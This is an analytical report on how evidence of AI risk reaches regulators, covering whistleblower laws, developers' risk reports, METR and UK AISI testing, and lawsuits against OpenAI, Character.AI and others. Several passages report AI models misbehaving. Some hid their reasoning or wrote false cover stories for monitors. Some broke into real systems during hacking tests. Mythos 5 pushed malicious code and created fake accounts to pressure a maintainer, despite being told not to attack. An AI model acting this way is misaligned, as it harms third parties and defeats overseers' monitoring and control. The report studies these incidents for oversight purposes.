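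Pao and colleagues write that Connecticut's S.B. 5, enacted in 2026, requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of all anonymized internal reports of catastrophic risk. This could prevent the kind of failure Valukas found at General Motors, where staff discussed the ignition switch for years without telling the board. California also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with directors every quarter.

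These quarterly reports stay inside the company, so they do not directly shorten the disclosure lag, but they make it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, warn that shareholders could use the reports to argue that a company misled investors about its risks. That possibility gives directors a reason to act on the warnings in the reports, though it may also encourage vague summaries.

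None of these state laws offers rewards like those for reporting healthcare fraud. Copying that system would not help much in California. There, 15% to 30% of SB 53's maximum fine would be $150,000 to $300,000 per violation, far less than the value of the shares Kokotajlo stood to lose.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report serious dangers from AI even when nobody has broken a law. No such law had passed by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to widen the proposals under discussion. In mid-September, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were also still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

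The European Union has a more direct route. In November 2025 its AI Office opened an encrypted online channel for anonymous reports of suspected violations of the AI Act. The EU's general protections against retaliation were due to cover such reports from August 2026. Anonymity is especially important here because an employee in San Francisco who reports to the AI Office may have little protection under European employment law.

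### Evidence and opinion

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026). Its more than two dozen unnamed sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

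OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources' claims about the tests are much more useful than their general fears, because records could confirm or refute the claims. But Mills published no test results, logs or internal messages, and did not say which models had hidden their reasoning or how often. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether a model evaded its monitors once in a contrived test or does so routinely. The two dozen sources also cannot show how common the fear is at companies with thousands of employees, since worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter.

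The employees' opinions are still some evidence of danger, because their jobs let them see models that no regulator has examined, and they have little obvious reason to exaggerate dangers that could reduce the value of their own shares. Senior people have expressed similar worries under their own names. In September, the head of alignment research at Anthropic wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Outsiders can therefore learn that people at these companies are worried, but most of the test results behind those worries remain secret.

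Documents can make employees' disclosures more effective, as the events of 2024 at OpenAI show. Former employees could prove what was in their exit agreements, and the company withdrew the terms within about a week of the first reports. The "Right to Warn" letter argued that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, but it disclosed no new evidence of a particular hazard, so officials had nothing specific to investigate.

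Officials can still use an opinion to decide what to ask for. The attorney general of California can issue subpoenas to follow up on the Axios account, as he did after the attack on Hugging Face.

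## What do voluntary disclosure and outside testing reveal about AI risks?

The employees who spoke to Axios supplied no test results, but AI developers publish many themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic released a risk report that described an eleven-month failure of its safeguards and corrected an earlier safety rating. Few firms in the older cases voluntarily disclosed anything comparable. Developers have also told the US government about some hazards before telling the public. But they seem to act fastest when the hazard is in other people's systems, and outsiders can check only part of what developers publish about their own.

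### Two early warnings

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organizations used it to secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear.

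The disclosure lag is unknown because it is unclear when Anthropic first saw this ability in tests or first briefed officials. Software makers did get some warning. Anthropic waited until June to offer the public a model of the same class, and then added safeguards against hacking.

A few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to access models they had no permission to use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes.

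The other early warning concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm, but they wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

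Officials had the evidence by December 2, when they issued two notices that were hard to reconcile. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while in the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the notices left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was.

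Outsiders cannot calculate the disclosure lag because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. The companies say only that they found the weaknesses "in recent months" and disclosed them "promptly", which could mean within a day or several weeks. Keeping the methods secret is reasonable, since attackers could use them. The dates seem less useful to attackers, though they might help a rival work out which model made the discovery.

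Anthropic had been more open when less was at stake. In July it published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

### Why it paid to speak

The imaginary solvent company had a strong reason to hide its rat study, which could have ended sales of the solvent. The cryptographic weaknesses did not threaten Anthropic's or OpenAI's products. They also might not have stayed secret for long, since two companies had found weaknesses independently and others could too. Reporting them also showed customers and investors how capable the unreleased models were. OpenAI had a similar incentive in July, when it told JFrog about a software flaw within a day but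 did not publicly mention its agents' earlier escapes.

Restricting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic more. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the delay among several safety measures that were "very costly to us commercially". That is plausible, since Anthropic gave up sales while it waited.

But caution also has commercial value. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and needed to convince investors that they were growing and convince governments that their models were acceptably safe. That month, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that at first only trusted testers would have access to the strongest of those abilities.

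General warnings are even easier for companies to issue. In an August letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Such a letter can help hospitals and water companies without revealing what any one developer has found in its own tests.

### What Anthropic published about its own failures

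Anthropic's risk report of August 14 is better evidence of candor, because much of it was embarrassing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, so nobody reviewed this traffic.

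Anthropic then used one of its models to search the old conversations. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that other problems of this kind were now more likely to exist.

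The report came out about four months after the gap closed. California's incident-reporting law probably would not have required Anthropic to report the gap, since nobody was hurt and no model had deceived the company. Anthropic's February report had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms. The company has since raised that rating to low.

The public version still leaves out important evidence. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, review the draft with access to internal messages and documents. The review objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment when it could have published an abstracted account. An AI model's opinion of its own developer is weak evidence, but Anthropic called these criticisms fair and still kept the incident secret.

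Companies can also miss evidence in their own files. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 test records, in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. In August, while gathering records to share with the testing nonprofit METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that break-in on September 9. The company then searched 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

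Anthropic disclosed the fourth break-in about a month after recognizing it, but almost eight months after it happened. METR's involvement helped before METR had read any of the missing records, because preparing them made Anthropic look again.

### What METR could check

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It bases this rating on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from any such misalignment.

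In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. Its main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. It considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

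The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited becomes weaker as models improve. It also depends on measuring those capabilities, which is getting harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on information from Anthropic.

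METR has also reviewed what Anthropic wrote about AI automating research and development. Its verdict on the February report appears in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and its verdict on the August one in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026):

| Section reviewed | What METR saw | METR's conclusion |
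|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February 2026 | The report and some private material | The report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | The internal report only | The risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| Automated research, August 2026 | The internal report and extensive private data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

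METR's greater access did not let the public see more of the evidence. METR had extensive private data when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe which evidence was missing, but readers still have to take its word for much of the reasoning.

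Since October 15, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has acknowledged the ties, but its critical findings suggest that they have not stopped it from disagreeing with Anthropic. Unlike a government inspector, however, METR needs Anthropic's continued permission to keep its access.

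Even with access, an independent inspector may not be able to assess the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers do not yet make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A laboratory could repeat the solvent company's rat study, but no equivalent test exists for this hazard.

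### When a government laboratory saw it first

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could hack. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorized actions, according to *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026).

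Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) confirms that no real-world harm resulted.

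A public body was running the test, so there was no disclosure lag here. AISI published an incident report on August 4, a week after the date in the incident's reference number.

It could also investigate the cause itself. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the maintainer as a simulated character, so an obvious defense was that it had honestly misunderstood the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this by replaying the task from just before the attack, with simulated internet responses. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

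After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A misunderstanding therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often recognized that someone might be testing its alignment.

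METR received descriptions of tests in Anthropic's risk report, whereas AISI could design its own tests, read the models' full reasoning and compare rival companies' products. AISI still needed Anthropic's cooperation, and the two agreed on terms that let a few researchers at each organization analyze the unredacted records. The incident also showed that outside testing can endanger the public, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

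### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, Reuters reported that the company had shelved it after internal tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's alignment standards, and The Wall Street Journal reported increased deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

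General Motors kept selling cars while it investigated the ignition switch, whereas OpenAI held back a product because of its own tests, without a regulator's order. It is unclear whether any regulator saw the results. The public reports that California requires cover only models that a company releases, and companies do not have to report deception as an incident if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Unless OpenAI volunteered the results or included them in a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, officials learned about the problem from the press and did not see the underlying data.

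### Has the old pattern ended?

Developers now publish evidence against themselves and sometimes act on it before anyone is hurt, which is grounds for optimism. Anthropic corrected its own rating, and OpenAI announced in August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Four leading developers, including Google and Meta, took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of the older industries gave outsiders this much access voluntarily. OpenAI's slowdown is weaker evidence than Anthropic's correction because it came after the attack on Hugging Face became public.

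Skeptics reply that a company can change its mind about what it discloses and promises. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI points out that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop development if it could not show that the risks were under control. Calvin also criticized a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test. Anthropic later walked back that claim. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better, but defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

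Anthropic also chooses the standard it reports against. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic wrote in August that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold, so they may well have met the old one. DuPont made a similar choice in 1978, when it adopted the more permissive definition of a normal liver reading, although Anthropic made its change in public.

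The optimists are right that these companies are more open than DuPont or the tobacco companies were, but the skeptics argue more convincingly that regulators can't rely on that openness. One company's openness also reveals little about its competitors. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic hopes its report will prompt other developers to look for the same gaps, but a developer that found one could probably keep quiet about it.

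## What have lawsuits against AI developers uncovered?

Discovery against AI developers has gone furthest in copyright cases, which concern publishers' and authors' income, not safety. In lawsuits over suicides and a school shooting, the best-known evidence came from victims' own chats and from employees who talked to reporters.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft staff wrote about publishers

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, for training AI models on its articles without permission. Other publishers sued too, and a federal court in New York now handles the cases together. On September 17, 2026, almost 33 months after the Times sued, a court memorandum quoting the companies' internal messages became public.

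Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were already "largely substitutive" (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*). Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, called the copying perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". He also suggested that it made a "complete mockery" of fair use (Moren, 2026, *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns*).

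Fair use lets people use copyrighted work without permission for some purposes. Judges consider, among other factors, whether the use harms the market for the original, so Turley's message helps the publishers. Hecht's view of the law matters less, because a judge will decide the legal question. The publishers chose these quotations for their own brief, and the surrounding messages might change how they read.

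The New York Times had argued since 2023 that ChatGPT competed with its journalism. The messages revealed no hidden danger, but they gave the Times proof that people inside the companies agreed. Claude Teague's survey of cancer research supplied the same kind of proof in the tobacco cases.

OpenAI answered in October that training had turned the articles into something new, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI also said that it had not bypassed paywalls, and that its expert had found only 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. That is about one per 833,000 conversations, but at the same rate ten billion conversations would contain 12,000 reproductions. The figure also doesn't refute Turley's point, because a chatbot can replace a news site without copying a sentence from it.

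There had been no ruling on fair use by November 2, when Rijo (2026) reported on the case in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, so the messages had not yet led to any judgment. The US government was supporting the companies' side.

In a case against Anthropic, evidence from company records led to a ruling, which in turn led to a settlement. In June 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated books. The judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files.

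Much of the record in the Times case is still secret. In September the news company Bloomberg Industry Group asked to join the case to unseal part of the record (PayAuthors, *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case*, 2026). Bloomberg complained that the public could not fully assess one of the judge's rulings because it cited blacked-out paragraphs. The publishers did not object to unsealing, but Microsoft did. The main request about which exhibits should stay sealed is not due until January 13, 2027.

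### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The publishers wanted ChatGPT's stored conversations to see how often it reproduced their articles. It took them more than a year and a half to get a usable sample:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May–June 2024 | The publishers ask for ChatGPT conversations |
| January 2025 | The court declines to make OpenAI keep all its logs |
| May 13, 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise delete |
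| November 7, 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations |
| December 15, 2025 | OpenAI hands them over with more than 19 billion redactions |
| January 22, 2026 | OpenAI supplies a less redacted version |
| April 2026 | An OpenAI employee testifies for a second time about the company's search tools |

In July 2026 the publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had pretended for two years that it could not efficiently search its training data or its logs. They say the April testimony showed that OpenAI had already run such searches and had a separate set of 78 million conversations with users' identities removed. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, and that it had to replace more than 1.7 million of the conversations chosen for the sample, over a million of them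 because it had deleted the originals.

Outsiders cannot check the most serious allegation because the public version of the testimony is largely blacked out. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the process. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that OpenAI considers its conduct routine for a heavily contested case.

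Judge Wang called the December sample "unusable" and the number of redactions "mind boggling". An AI tool had made an average of roughly a thousand redactions per conversation. Wang also said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had obeyed the May order. That remark expressed doubt but was not a finding that OpenAI hid evidence.

If the publishers are right, the dispute also matters for safety cases. A family suing over a suicide might want to know how often ChatGPT gave other users similar answers. OpenAI could search for those answers only if it had the logs and the tools to search them, and the family would have to rely on what OpenAI said about both.

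### Suicides and self-harm

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him for months, and that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. They also allege that OpenAI cut short safety testing of the model, GPT-4o, to release it ahead of a competitor. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards.

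Raine's family already had the conversations because they were on his phone. In an amended complaint, the family also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on discussing suicide before Raine died, citing versions of the rules that the company had published. They therefore did not need discovery for either claim, but they would need it to show what OpenAI's unpublished tests had found and who decided to shorten those tests.

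On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls about a month later. In October 2025 it disclosed that in a given week about 0.15% of users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

These changes came after publicity about the harm but before the lawsuit had time to produce internal documents. OpenAI may already have been working on some of them, but the suit probably influenced the timing. The blog post also revealed some of what OpenAI knew about the risk. It is unclear when the company first learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it took to disclose the problem.

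More suits have followed, and they make different claims about how the harm happened:

- A mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.
- Tech Justice Law, an organization that represents plaintiffs, filed three suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.
- Parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
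- A couple in North Carolina allege that Google's Gemini, on a school laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plot, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, and the number of suits is weak evidence of how often chatbots cause harm. With over a billion people using AI, some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. A plaintiff has to show that the chatbot made a difference, as smokers once had to show that cigarettes had caused their cancer. These plaintiffs start with better evidence than the smokers had, because chat transcripts record exactly what the product told the user.

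### Character.AI's settlement and bankruptcy

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders had worked. Her complaint alleged that the founders left because Google thought a similar chatbot was too risky to release. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no jury examined that claim.

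Several states opened investigations after the Garcia suit and identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). This restriction went much further than OpenAI's parental controls, but no regulator had ordered it, and the states have warned that a new owner could reverse it.

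Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later, a group of attorneys general told the court that the company had marketed the service as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). This is also an allegation, but the states' filing includes figures from the company's own records, which Kentucky had used in a lawsuit.

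The dispute then moved to the company's plan to sell its users' chats. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the chats included the conversations of 2.1 million minors, and the only bidder the company had named was a firm set up a day before it was selected. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. It said the buyer would not receive the accounts and data of under-18s.

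Banning the sale of children's chatbot conversations protects their privacy, but if someone deletes the conversations because nobody is allowed to buy them, later plaintiffs and researchers will lose evidence. The conversations show what the chatbots told children, and the company's internal records might show what staff knew about it. A court could prevent the loss by having an independent custodian keep a sealed copy of the conversations.

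Bankruptcy also normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, while states can usually continue to enforce their laws. The states may therefore be better able than the families to get the remaining records. Bankruptcy can still lead to disclosure. Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy plan, for example, requires it to make more than 30 million documents public. Nothing similar will happen at Character.AI unless the states or creditors ask for it.

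### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. Later in February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that some OpenAI employees had wanted to alert them.

OpenAI said it had banned the account but had not seen a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. British Columbia alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended calling the police. The province relies on the Journal's unnamed sources for this allegation, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Discovery could test it, because messages from June 2025 should show who recommended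 what and who made the decision.

The information was about a dangerous user, not a product defect, so most of the reporting duties in earlier cases would not have covered it. The delay was about eight months, and here a prompt report might have saved lives directly, without any new regulation. But if companies reported every flagged account and one in 1,000 belonged to a future attacker, police would investigate 999 other people for each attacker. Some users might also stop confiding in a chatbot about violent thoughts they would never act on.

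Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa after the Journal's report, and OpenAI promised to refer more cases to the police. Both events followed a leak to the press, before any lawsuit could have forced OpenAI to release documents. British Columbia now alleges that OpenAI did not make the reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

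Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, reported that by early September, 30 witnesses, including teachers and students, were suing in California, in addition to seven earlier cases from victims' families. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued on September 21, seeking damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, was still calling for national safeguards, according to Omid (2026), in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*.

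### What Musk's lawsuit showed about OpenAI's leaders

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Some of the exhibits are about who controlled the company. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him within a day that Microsoft had set up a new subsidiary, according to Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*.

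Testimony by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, is more relevant to safety. He described a 52-page memo he wrote for the board before it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying. A board that cannot trust its chief executive will struggle to judge whether a model is safe to release. But the memo is one executive's accusation about Altman's honesty, not a test result showing that a model was dangerous.

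Sutskever's testimony became public around the start of November 2025. Days earlier, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had let OpenAI restructure on conditions that included a safety committee with the power to stop a release. Publication of the testimony therefore cannot have caused those conditions.

### Why discovery is harder with AI

The product may no longer exist by the time a case is ready. Mark Hood could find old General Motors ignition switches in salvage yards, but nobody can buy an old version of ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after the Raines sued. Even if a company keeps the model, an expert would need the hidden instructions, filters and saved user information that shaped its answers at the time. The expert would also have to ask each question many times, because the answers can vary.

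Sampling the logs works well for finding common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If one conversation in a million contained a dangerous answer, a sample of 20 million would include about 20 of them. If the rate were one in 100 million, a service with ten billion conversations would have given about 100 dangerous answers, but the sample would have an 82% chance of containing none. Finding those answers means searching all the logs, which usually only the company can do.

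Users' privacy is a real concern, though it also gives companies a convenient argument against disclosure. OpenAI (2025) objected that a copyright case did not justify handing over 20 million user conversations. Wang accepted that the concern was sincere but found that removing names and keeping the logs under a protective order was enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Those safeguards may be less adequate for conversations about suicide, which can identify someone without a name. Orders to keep logs also override the wishes of users who thought they had deleted them.

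A settlement can end discovery before any of these problems is solved, as it did for the families who sued Character.AI. But a settlement could also require the company to preserve the model and its test records. California is probably in a better position than the families to insist on that in its own suit against OpenAI.
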